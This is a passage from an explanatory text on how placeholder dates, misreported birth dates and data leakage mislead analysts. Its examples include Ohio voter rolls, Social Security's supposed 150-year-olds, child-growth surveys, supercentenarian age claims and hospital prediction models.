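Registration dates also caused problems when states acted on the matches. Indiana told its registrars to cancel a registration if one in another state had the same name and birth date and a later registration date, on the assumption that the voter had abandoned the older one. But some states record when a voter first registered, and others record when the record last changed. If a voter moves away and comes back, the state may revive the original registration with its original date.

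In 2,542 of the pairs that really were one person, the only vote was cast under the older registration. Cancelling the older registrations would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented. Pairs with known digits are not a random sample, but Goel and colleagues point out that even if double voting were five or ten times as common, the policy would still do more harm than good by this measure.

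### Ohio voters "born" in 1800 and 1900

In August 2018 a Republican narrowly led a special election for Ohio's 12th congressional district. The right-wing site Breitbart claimed that the voter roll contained 170 voters over 116, that 72 of them had voted in 2016, and that this pointed to fraud. The fact-checking site Snopes examined the roll and found 164 voters over 116. All but one had a recorded birth date of 1 January 1800 or 1 January 1900.

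Ohio's Secretary of State explained that before June 1974 the law had not required voters to give a birth date, so county election boards had used placeholders. The file supports this account. Snopes found 54,935 voters in the district with a *registration* date of 1 January 1900, which no living voter could have, so default dates were clearly common. The voters with impossible ages were also fairly evenly divided between the parties.

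On an Ohio voter's record, a birth date of 1 January 1900 most likely means that the person registered before mid-1974 and was at least about 60 by 2018. The date is therefore a proxy for being an older voter. Older people vote at high rates, so, unsurprisingly, many of the people with this date had voted. On an unemployment claim, the same date could mean that state staff had found fraud, and the date alone does not show which meaning applies.

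### The 150-year-olds in the Social Security database

On 11 February 2025 Elon Musk said in the Oval Office that a quick look at Social Security had turned up people who were 150 years old. Social Security's computers use COBOL, an old programming language with no special format for dates. According to an explanation that was circulating within days of his remark, the agency's programs count dates from 20 May 1875, when diplomats signed the Metre Convention, so a missing birth date appears as 1875.

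Respected outlets repeated the claim. FlowingData's *150 year olds probably not receiving social security benefits* (2025) quoted WIRED's version. Jacobson's *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?* (2025) reported that experts on the agency found it plausible. Hussein's *New Social Security chief contradicts Trump's claims* (2025) presented a default birth date more than 150 years ago as fact.

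The explanation is almost certainly wrong for these records. Thompson (2025) points out in *1875 Social Security rumor* that neither COBOL nor ISO 8601, the international standard for writing dates, has a default of 1875. An edition of the standard mentioned 20 May 1875, but only to specify the calendar. The date would also have been a poor placeholder because Social Security created its main file of benefit payments in 1962, when someone born in 1875 would have been 87 and quite possibly drawing a pension.

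The data are stronger evidence. On 17 February Musk posted a table of everyone in the database whose record did not show a death. These are some of the oldest groups, with rounded figures:

| Recorded age | Records |
|---|---|
| 110s | 3.63 million |
| 120s | 3.47 million |
| 130s | 3.94 million |
| 140s | 3.54 million |
| 150s | 1.35 million |
| 160s | 0.12 million |

A person born on 20 May 1875 would have been 149 that day, so a default of 1875 should make the group in their 140s unusually large. That group is smaller than the group in their 130s. Thousands of default dates could still go unnoticed among 3.5 million records, but iter.ca's *There is no 1875 epoch* uses finer data and found no spike at 1875. Its data came from a 1% sample of Social Security numbers that the agency released in 2007. The sample also included thousands of people with birth years before 1870, and it used a separate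 code for a missing year.

The Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General had already documented a better explanation in *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023). The agency's master file of numbers had 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death. The auditors thought most had died decades ago, before electronic death reporting. One man born in 1895 died in 1956. His birth date in the file was probably right, but nobody entered his death, even though the agency paid his widow a survivor's pension until 1973.

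This explanation fits Musk's table well. The groups aged 100 or older add up to about 20.8 million. The auditors had counted 18.9 million at the end of 2020, and people from four more birth years had since turned 100.

The auditors found that only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million people were receiving payments, at a time when the Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 Americans were 100 or older. About 98% were receiving no payments and had no reported earnings for 50 years. Hussein adds that since 2015 the Social Security Administration has automatically stopped payments to anyone over 115. The agency's acting commissioner, Lee Dudek, mentioned only missing dates of death in a statement that Hussein took as seeming to confirm the default-date story. The agency's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) also mentions only missing dates of death.

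Missing death records do not explain every implausible age. Musk's table includes nearly 2,800 people over 200, who would have been at least 110 when Social Security began issuing numbers in 1936. Typing errors seem a more likely cause of those entries. Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Have Social Security Numbers for 6.5 Million 112 Year Olds* quotes an earlier audit that also found wrong birth dates among people receiving benefits. In 2014, 266 people were being paid under birth dates before June 1901, but only 13 were likely to be that old. The agency's own records indicated a later birth for the other 253.

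People have used some of these Social Security numbers for fraud, though not in the way Musk implied. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's 2015 audit, *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry*, began with a man who had opened bank accounts under several numbers, including two belonging to people born in 1886 and 1893. The later audit found that employers and workers had reported $8.5 billion in earnings from 2016 to 2020 under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. A missing death record makes a number easier to misuse because banks and agencies check applicants against a list of the dead. But most of the numbers without a recorded death showed no sign of misuse.

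The agency had long declined to fill in the missing deaths. It estimated that doing so would cost up to $9.7 million, and worried about exposing the personal data of living people wrongly presumed dead. Its system for handling death reports from states is similarly cautious, and rejects those that do not match closely enough. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) counted about 2 million rejections among 17 million reports from 2021 to 2025. A looser match would record more real deaths, but might also record some living people as dead.

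In 2025 the government changed its approach. NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records* (2025) reported that the agency had marked 12.3 million people with a recorded age of 120 or more as dead. Some harder cases remained, such as people with two or more birth dates on file. City Desk's *When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (2025), a reprinted Washington Post report, gives the criteria for 7.3 million of them: a birth date after 1871 and before March 1905, no earnings for 45 years, no change of address for 50 years, and no entry in a database of people receiving benefits. A former senior official said the agency had assumed these deaths without clear evidence.

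The assumption is very likely right for nearly all of them, since nobody has a documented age above 122. The risk is to living people whose recorded birth dates are wrong. Excluding people on benefits protects pensioners like the 253 in the earlier audit, but not those with neither benefits nor recent earnings.

By October 2026 the Social Security Administration had added 17 million dates of death from its own systems and State Department data, according to its *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026). The agency did not say how many came from records of an actual death. Any dates that staff presumed would be new placeholders, and a researcher who used them to calculate lifespans would get the wrong answer.

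## Misrecorded birth dates that produced false research findings

Misrecorded birth dates have also misled researchers. In surveys of poorer countries, children with January birthdays appear shorter for their age than children with December birthdays, and two published studies attributed this to the seasons. The difference comes largely from mothers and interviewers guessing the month of birth. Researchers still disagree about whether many of the world's oldest people are as old as their records indicate.

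### How interviewers arrive at a birth month

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) supply much of the world's data on child nutrition. Interviewers measure children under five and ask a caregiver, usually the mother, when each child was born. Many families have no birth certificate and do not celebrate birthdays. In those cases interviewers start with the child's age in years or the birth year, then narrow down the month by asking about memorable events or seasons. If nobody knows the day, the survey enters the 15th.

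Interviewers can leave the birth month blank, but they seldom do. Only 0.61% of children in India and 1.36% in Nigeria have no recorded month. Pressing for an answer makes sense, because leaving out children of uncertain age would bias the sample. But the resulting file doesn't distinguish guesses from dates copied from a certificate.

Larsen, Headey and Masters (2019), in *Misreporting Month of Birth*, pooled the records of 990,231 children from 163 of these surveys in 62 countries. They used the standard measure of a child's growth:

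height-for-age score = (child's height − average height of healthy children of the same age and sex) / standard deviation of those heights

A child with a score below −2 counts as stunted. The average score rose steadily by birth month from January to December, then dropped by 0.32 between December and the following January. That gap is large, since a similar gap in Indian data, of 0.37, equalled the difference between children whose mothers had no schooling and those whose mothers had finished secondary school.

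### Two girls of the same age and height

Imagine two girls, both born on 15 June 2020 and both 91 cm tall when an interviewer measures them on 15 December 2022. Their mothers remember the year but not the month. The interviewer settles on January for one girl and December for the other. With rounded reference heights and a standard deviation of 3.5 cm, their scores are:

| | Birth date | Age when measured | Average height at that age | Score |
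|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth for both girls | 15 June 2020 | 30 months | 91.0 cm | 0 |
| First girl's record | 15 January 2020 | 35 months | 94.5 cm | −1.0 |
| Second girl's record | 15 December 2020 | 24 months | 86.0 cm | +1.4 |

The guesses are random, but their effects do not cancel out, because the year is right. A child wrongly recorded as born in January must have been born later that year, so she is younger than recorded and looks short for her recorded age. One wrongly recorded as born in December must have been born earlier that year, so she looks tall.

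The two girls' scores differ by 2.4. If 11% of the children in each month had errors like theirs, the January and December averages would differ by about 0.27. Larsen and colleagues did a more detailed calculation, using a simulated population with heights like those in the surveys. Giving 11% of the children a random birth month reproduced the gap of 0.32. The surveys include babies, who grow faster, so the same error distorts their scores more. The 11% is a simplification. Many mothers probably know roughly when in the year a child was born, in which case more children have wrong months but the errors are smaller.

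### Why the gap is not seasonal

Larsen and colleagues found the gap in every major region, whereas a gap caused by weather or harvests should differ between the northern and southern hemispheres. The observed gap was larger where births were less well documented. It was about 0.4 in sub-Saharan Africa and in the Middle East and North Africa, but less than 0.2 in Latin America and the Caribbean, where birth registration is much better. It was also smaller when interviewers saw a birth record or the mother could read.

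Comparing countries with different calendars provides a more telling test. In Nepal, where the year generally begins in April, height scores drop in April. In Ethiopia, where the year begins in September, the data show changes around that time and also in January, perhaps because some people there use the international calendar. Disease or food shortages are unlikely to explain changes that follow each country's calendar.

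Weight-for-age showed the same pattern as height-for-age, but weight-for-height, which does not use the child's age, did not. A bad season could also produce this result by reducing height and weight together, so this test is weaker than the calendar one. The gap stayed at about 0.3 after the researchers allowed for the child's age, household wealth, parents' education, water supply and sanitation.

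They found a second artefact, caused by rounding ages down. If a mother says her child is two and the interviewer adds no months, a child aged two years and five months is recorded as exactly two and looks tall for her age. Scores therefore jump at each birthday. Part of this jump reflects real growth problems in early childhood, and allowing for age reduced it from 0.3 to 0.13. The jump appears in Nepal and Ethiopia much as it does elsewhere, which fits an error that depends on birthdays rather than the calendar year.

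### The studies of birth season and nutrition

Two studies mistook the birth-month artefact for a real effect on children's growth. Lokshin and Radyakin (2012) found the gap of 0.37 in India. Dorelien (2015) found a similar pattern in 30 African countries, with a difference of about three percentage points in stunting. According to Larsen and colleagues, both studies wrongly inferred that being born early in the year worsens growth, and that seasonal help such as extra public health programmes is therefore needed.

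The analysis is flawed because the researchers use the recorded birth month both as the supposed cause and to calculate age, from which they calculate the outcome. An error in the month therefore creates a correlation between the recorded month and the outcome even if season of birth has no effect.

Season of birth may still matter. Studies in rural Gambia found seasonal differences in premature birth and in babies' size, and those measurements do not rely on anyone remembering a date years later. But Larsen and colleagues argue that researchers cannot use surveys like the DHS to separate a real seasonal effect from the artefact created by misrecorded birth dates.

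The same errors affect research on droughts, economic crises and fasting in pregnancy, where researchers use birth dates to work out which children an event could have harmed. Larsen and colleagues simulated an event that lowered the height scores of exposed newborns by 0.48. When they added wrong birth months, the estimated harm was too large for an event in January and February and too small for one in June and July. An event in November and December appeared beneficial once about 24% of children had random birth months. They estimated that six of the 163 surveys exceeded this level, with random months for 30 to 41% of children.

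National stunting rates are much less sensitive to these errors. In the simulation, giving 11% of children a random birth month raised the rate only from 35.2% to 35.7%, because the errors make some children look taller for their age and others shorter. The data can therefore be accurate enough to estimate how many children are stunted but not when those children were born.

### Patterns in the records of people over 110

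Larsen and colleagues could detect wrong birth dates because young children grow, so their height roughly indicates their age. Height can't be used this way to check the ages of old people. Saul Newman, who studies ageing at Oxford, told Michigan Public (2024) that no physical measure can validate a person's age, so consistent errors in the paperwork are "undetectable".

Newman therefore looked for patterns across many records of supercentenarians, people aged 110 or older. *Supercentenarian and remarkable age records exhibit patterns indicative of clerical errors* (Newman, 2024) reports that the number of such records fell by 69 to 82% when US states introduced birth certificates. Birth certificates make it harder to get an age wrong or lie about it, but they don't shorten lives. If nothing else changed, 69 to 82% of the records from before registration would be false.

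Robert Young, who checks extreme ages for the Gerontology Research Group and Guinness World Records, challenged the finding in comments on a 2019 blog post, *Are supercentenarians mostly superfrauds?*. He suggested that it might instead reflect recent cases still waiting for validation and Americans' move to the cities. Newman replied that cutting off the data at earlier dates made no difference, and that he had used each person's state of birth and adjusted for its population at the time.

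Those are good answers, but Graph Paper Diaries' *Life expectancy and record keeping* (2019) points out another difficulty. The number of supercentenarians in Newman's graph peaks about 15 years before registration and is already falling when registration begins. Record-keeping may have been improving before it became complete, or military drafts may have made people prove their ages. Either explanation would still point to bad records, but the 69 to 82% would then not measure the effect of birth certificates alone.

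Newman also found that supercentenarians' birthdays cluster on days of the month divisible by five. An earlier version of his abstract, quoted by Roughly Daily, also lists the first of the month, a common default date. People who invent or estimate dates often choose round numbers, which births do not naturally favour. An ordinary year has 71 days divisible by five, so about 19% of genuine birthdays should fall on one.

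In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 records have such a birthday. If every false record has one, about 130 of the 300 are false and about 170 are genuine, so a single record dated 15 March 1890 could be either. Even a rounded date does not prove a false age, because writing 15 March for a child born on the 13th changes the age by only two days. The registration finding cannot show which individual records are false either, since some people from states without birth certificates really did live to 110.

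### How a few errors become many

False ages become more common in older groups because people who are younger than their recorded age are less likely to die than others with the same recorded age. In a hypothetical population of a million people recorded as 80, suppose 1,000 are really 70. If 2% of the real 80-year-olds reach 100, and one in 1,000 of those reaches 110, about 20 people with correct records will reach 110. The other 1,000 need only reach 100 to be recorded as 110, and if 1% of them do, 10 people will have false records. The share of false records will have risen from 0.1% at a recorded age of 80 to 33% at 110.

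This process could also produce a false finding about ageing. Barbi and colleagues reported that the risk of death stops rising among the very oldest Italians. In *Plane inclinations* (2018), Newman argued that age errors are enough to explain the result, because younger people misrecorded as very old would lower that group's death rate. Kenneth Wachter, one of Barbi's co-authors, replied that Italian birth certificates were very accurate because educated officials had entered births in order in bound volumes. Newman's argument shows that age errors could produce the result, but not that Italian records contained enough of them to do so.

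### The demographers' reply: individual validation

Demographers agree that most unchecked claims of extreme age are false. Young, Desjardins and colleagues (2011), in *Typologies of Extreme Longevity Myths*, compared deaths in US Social Security records with a list of validated supercentenarians. They put the share of invalid claims at 65% for ages 110 to 111 and 98% by 115, but these figures count every claim that nobody had validated, and a few of those may be true. To identify false claims, demographers check each person, ideally by finding a birth record, linking it to the right person and reconstructing the whole family.

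They say they did this in the "blue zones", places where an unusually high share of people live past 90. Austad and Pes (2025), in *The validity of Blue Zones demography*, defend four of them: six villages in Sardinia, the Nicoya peninsula in Costa Rica, the Greek island of Ikaria, and Okinawa in Japan. Pes helped discover the Sardinian zone. Austad and Pes stress that blue zones have never been about people over 110, so Newman's two patterns do not directly apply to these zones.

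In Sardinia, researchers compared civil records from 1866 onwards with church registers and family trees. Parents there often gave a baby the name of a child who had recently died, which makes it easy to match an old person to the wrong birth record. The researchers found one such case, in which a woman recorded as 110 had been confused with an older sister of the same name, born three years earlier. In Nicoya, they checked 35 supposed centenarians and found that one, who claimed to be 107, was not yet 100. In a sample of 52 Okinawan centenarians, three had a stated age that differed from their documented age by more than a year.

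Errors at that rate could not explain the Sardinian zone. People born there between 1880 and 1900 were nearly three times as likely to reach 100 as other Sardinians, so nearly two thirds of the zone's recorded centenarians would have to be people who never reached 100 to remove the difference.

Some of Newman's other evidence is also weaker against the validated data. He points out that 42% of Costa Rican centenarians had misstated their age in an earlier census (Fortune, 2024), but the Nicoya researchers used a birth registry that dates from 1883. *Supercentenarian superfraud update* (2024) reports his remark that Okinawa's centenarians cluster where American bombs destroyed the record halls. Austad and Pes answer that copies of the birth records survived on microfilm.

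In *The Science Behind Blue Zones*, an open letter on the website of the blue-zones author Dan Buettner, Pes and five colleagues add that birth dates in the validated data show no unusual clustering. This is useful evidence against widespread guessing, but it would not rule out stolen identities, because a person who took a dead sibling's identity would be recorded with the sibling's real birth date.

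### Newman's answer: copied errors agree

Newman objects that the documents used to validate an age can agree because clerks copied them from one another. His example is Carrie White, an American whom Guinness World Records accepted as the world's oldest person. A worker at a mental institution had recorded her age incorrectly, and every later document repeated the mistake. Her record survived 24 years of scrutiny until 2012, when an older document showed that she had been recorded as 116 when she was 102.

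Newman also asks readers to imagine 100 genuine supercentenarians, one of whom changes places with a younger sibling and hands over the papers. Young objected that the records would still be 99% accurate, and that demographers had already caught identity switches in Italy. Young is right about the arithmetic, but Newman argues that nobody knows whether the real error rate is one in 100 or much higher. In an essay that appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy* (2026), he asks how demographers can know that errors are rare if they cannot detect them, and the cases they have caught do not show how many they have missed.

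The argument about copying applies less to some places than to others. Young and colleagues recommend using corroborating records from separate original sources. Sardinia has such records because priests and civil officials kept separate books, so one clerk's error would not normally appear in both. Ikaria's evidence is weaker. Most of its oldest residents had no birth record, the island's registers are complete only from 1913, and Austad and Pes rely on an unpublished report from 2009.

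The Ikaria researchers interviewed everyone over 90 on the island. Newman says at least 72% of Greece's recorded centenarians were cases of pension fraud, in which relatives left a death unreported to keep collecting the pension. An interview rules out this kind of fraud, but it cannot reliably show whether a living person is 91 or 96.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still disagree. *Red zones*, a journal article from 2025, agrees with Newman. *Blue Zones, an Analysis of Existing Evidence through a Scoping Review*, also from 2025, treats the Sardinian, Okinawan and Nicoyan zones as established but Ikaria as under investigation. It finds no scientific basis for Loma Linda in California, which Buettner had added to the list. Austad and Pes, who published their defence that December, acknowledge that Okinawa no longer qualifies, which they attribute to war and westernised living,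 and that the Nicoya zone is shrinking.

Newman's book *Morbid* appeared in October 2026 and revived the argument. In a statement to WNYC's *How to Live Forever (or Die Trying)*, Buettner said that Austad and Pes had "explicitly debunked" Newman's theories. That overstates their article, which defends four places and does not refute the patterns among people over 110. *Supplementary Note 3*, part of another defence of the blue zones, calls misreported ages in that group a problem "both real and well known in demography".

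Michel Poulain, the demographer who validated the Sardinian ages, told WNYC that sceptical colleagues had sent him to the island in 2000 expecting him to find errors, but he soon found the records convincing. He also said there was "no proof" that Loma Linda was a blue zone. Buettner conceded that he had named it one when there were no clear criteria.

Fletcher (2026) accepts that age errors systematically produce false centenarians but adds that "even the debunkers are missing the mark" (*The long standing dumpster fire of ‘longevity science’ books*, a review of *Morbid*, 30 November).

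The evidence for long lives in Sardinia is good, and much better than the evidence for Ikaria or Loma Linda. Researchers still don't know how many validated supercentenarians have false ages. In 2019 Newman proposed measuring age from isotopes in the body, which would not depend on documents. Young replied that nobody had shown that such a method could accurately establish age.

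## Hospital records: patient numbers, test times and asthma

Hospital records describe what staff did as well as how ill the patients were, so a model trained on them may predict cancer or death partly from how a hospital numbers, tests or treats its patients. This can happen even when every entry is accurate, whereas the problem in the nutrition surveys came from guessed birth months.

### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

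The KDD Cup is a data mining contest. The medical equipment maker Siemens organised the 2008 contest, which was about breast cancer. Siemens supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on their mammograms (breast X-rays), of which 623 were cancerous. The software had described each spot with 117 measurements, which Siemens did not explain. The data also included each patient's identification number.

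The winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues, report in *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008) that these numbers fell into ranges with very different cancer rates:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

A patient's number cannot affect her health. Perlich and colleagues guessed that Siemens had combined records from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre, where few patients have cancer, and a treatment centre, where many do. The organisers later said they had instead combined records from different periods to get more cancer cases. Under either explanation, the number indicated which batch a record came from. The number ranges also predicted cancer in the contest's test data, so no one could detect the problem from the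 official scores.

In one task, contestants ranked the spots so that radiologists could find as many cancer patients as possible with few false alarms. On patients the team had held back from training, a simple model found on average about 83% of the cancer patients within the permitted range of false alarms. Adding the patient number range to the model raised this to 88%.

The patient numbers made a much bigger difference in the other task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. Models built without the numbers usually listed someone with cancer within about the first 200 patients, while those built with them got to around 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 and won by a wide margin. Listing the 970 or so test patients with numbers above 4,870,000 would have done nearly as well, without using the mammograms.

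Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem, because the image measurements also partly revealed which range a number fell in. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to predict the range from the 117 measurements, using only harmless spots so that tumours could not reveal it. The model's AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

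They suspected differences in equipment, which can identify a source much as a hospital's mark on an X-ray does. The experiment cannot confirm this, because patients from different sources may also have differed in age or breast tissue. But it shows that a model could partly infer the batch, and therefore the cancer rate, from the images alone. Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the contestants had probably benefited without knowing it, and that everyone's scores overestimated performance on new patients.

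### What makes a feature legitimate

Two members of the winning team later helped to write *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), which gives the standard definition of leakage. It defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the outcome to be predicted) that should not legitimately be available to the model. What is legitimate depends on the task, so the same column can be acceptable in one model and leakage in another.

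For predictions about the future, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, had already given a precise rule. A model predicts an outcome *y* from features *x*. It makes the prediction at time *t*(*x*), and the outcome becomes settled only later, at *t*(*x*) + Δ*t*. To avoid leakage, the training data must meet this condition for every record *i*:

every value in *x*ᵢ dates from time *t*(*x*ᵢ) or earlier, and no later information has altered it

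The requirement about later alterations is easy to overlook and hard to meet when staff keep updating a database. The birth dates on pseudo claims violate it, because states changed them after finding fraud.

Rosset and colleagues accept features that are fairly useful for prediction even if they are not causes, and they treat the patient numbers as a borderline case. If a patient was in a particular group because she had cancer, as seems to have happened in the contest, her number reveals the outcome and the model should not use it. If the groups instead corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, using the number would be legitimate, although giving the model the region directly would be better.

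According to *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), mathbabe's blog notes on a lecture by Perlich, a student suggested that the organisers should have renumbered the patients at random. Perlich asked whether that would be enough, since patients from one source could have other things in common. She also pointed out that whether to use the patient number depends on how people will use the model. If new patients get numbers under the same scheme, using the number may be best, but it doesn't help with a patient whose number falls in a new range.

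An attempt to prevent leakage can also cause it. In another 2008 contest, run by the professional society INFORMS, teams had to identify hospital patients with pneumonia. Each hospital record listed up to four diagnoses, and the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes. This left an empty list for any patient whose only diagnosis was pneumonia. In the test data, a record with no diagnoses was certain to be a pneumonia case.

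Rosset and colleagues, who won this contest too, estimated that the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly higher than the runner-up's entire model. Their entry scored 0.88, and it scored the same without the feature they had built to exploit the leak, probably because their software had constructed an equivalent from the other columns. A team that had not noticed the empty lists could easily have built a model that relied on them.

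### When doctors order tests

Doctors routinely create the same kind of informative missingness that the INFORMS organisers created by accident, because they choose which patients to test. A hospital has a blood test result only if somebody ordered the test, usually because something about the patient worried them. A patient with no result probably seemed well.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information these decisions carry. They examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. The outcome was whether the records showed the patient as alive three years later. The hospitals learned of deaths mainly by matching patients to Social Security's list of deaths, so a patient whose death went unmatched would count as a survivor.

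For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test predicted survival, whatever the result, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count, a test that can indicate infection or leukaemia, and 92.9% of them survived, compared with about 96.1% of those who did not have the test. Tested patients were older on average, but their odds of death were still 45% higher after adjustment for age, sex and race.

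Suppose a developer fills in the missing counts with the average. The model then cannot tell a patient whose doctor saw no need for a test from one whose doctor was worried but got an average result. (A separate column marking untested patients would preserve the difference.)

The time of a test could reveal more than its result:

| White cell count | When the test took place | Alive after three years |
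|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests are also much more common among patients staying in the hospital, but that explained only part of the pattern.

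Agniel and colleagues then compared how well test results and test timing predicted survival. One set of models used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. The researchers could compare consecutive tests for 210 kinds of test. For 174 of these, at least one of the two sets of models predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 (68%).

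That figure leaves out the 36 tests for which neither timing nor results helped, and timing was the better predictor for 56% of all 210. The figure also depends heavily on the interval between tests. When the models had only one test to work with, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 kinds of test and the hour of the day for 104. For 127 of the 210 tests, timing and results together predicted better than either alone. The researchers kept the models simple to compare the two kinds of information, and did not intend them for use on patients.

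Testing habits also affect who ends up in medical research, because researchers often select patients whose records contain enough data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients classed as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. A study that required many test results would therefore include too many sick people.

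### Whether test timing is a fair predictor

Test timing satisfies Rosset and colleagues' rule because the hospital knows the time of an order as soon as a doctor places it. The rule allows non-causal features such as this one, even though postponing a test from 4 am to 4 pm would not help the patient live longer.

Agniel and colleagues argue that analysts who treat timing as noise discard useful information. A test order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. Timing can also substitute for missing results. Insurance claims often show that a test took place but not what it found, and a repeat soon afterwards suggests that the first result was abnormal.

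This is a good argument as long as the hospital's practice stays the same. In an invented example, 200 patients a year have a blood test at 4 am, and 15% of them die within three years. The laboratory then moves some routine work to the night shift, which adds 1,800 patients, of whom 5% die. The death rate among patients tested at 4 am falls to 6% (30 + 90 = 120 deaths among 2,000 patients). A model that still uses the 15% rate will predict 300 deaths, although nobody's health has changed. Agniel and colleagues recommend updating such models as practice changes, and warn that one built on their data might work only at those two hospitals.

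A prediction based on timing may also be more useful to a manager planning how many beds the hospital needs, who does not know what each doctor thinks, than to the doctor who ordered the test at 4 am and already knows that the patient is a cause for concern. If doctors came to rely on the model and ordered fewer tests, the timing of tests might become less predictive.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

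In the mid-1990s a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its programs, which produced rules that people could read, learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that their death rate fell below that of the general population.

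Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma rule too. They could have corrected that error, but they could not inspect the networks for others like it, such as a rule that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

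Caruana and colleagues later returned to another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + … + terms for some pairs of features

Each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at and redraw. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more complex method that is hard to inspect. Being readable therefore did not make the model less accurate than either method on this dataset.

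The graphs showed that some recorded values were placeholders. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A blood test of kidney function also used 0 as a placeholder, and the model predicted a lower risk for patients with that value, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked healthy.

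The asthma graph again showed a lower risk of death. The patients had asthma, the hospital knew this when they arrived, and fewer of them died, so the pattern did not come from a placeholder or a leak. Using the prediction to decide who needed care would have been an error, because the low death rate was a result of the care.

In an invented example, 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma all go to intensive care and 50 die, although 200 would have died at home. Patients without asthma receive ordinary care, and 11% die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. If a hospital sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it would start with those who have asthma, and their deaths would rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to know the risk under an intervention, sending the patient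 home, but the records contain hardly any people with asthma who were sent home.

As with the loan file, a random test set would not expose this mistake, and neither would an external test at a hospital that treated asthma the same way.

Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. An insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care wants the 5% figure. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

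The repair involves guesswork. Setting the asthma graph to zero gives these patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar people without asthma, which is still too low if their untreated risk is higher. The graph could be redrawn so that asthma raises the risk, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from the data. Other features may need similar repairs. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

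The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation but does not test it. Slides from a talk by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If that is part of the reason for their lower risk, some of these patients may have arrived less ill, and part of the difference would have existed before treatment. The intensive-care explanation is still plausible enough that using the unrepaired model to send people home would have been reckless.

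### Clinical models since then

Some models that hospitals and health systems have used rely on signs that doctors have already acted. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The health technology company Epic supplied the tool to hospitals across the United States. One of the tool's features was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors often give because they suspect an infection.

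A tool that rereads the record throughout the day may already have data on the antibiotics when it makes its prediction, so using that data need not break the rule on timing. But the tool's warning may come after the doctor has started treatment. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide from October 2025, cautions that a prediction made too close to the event mostly reflects what staff already know. Its example is predicting death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care.

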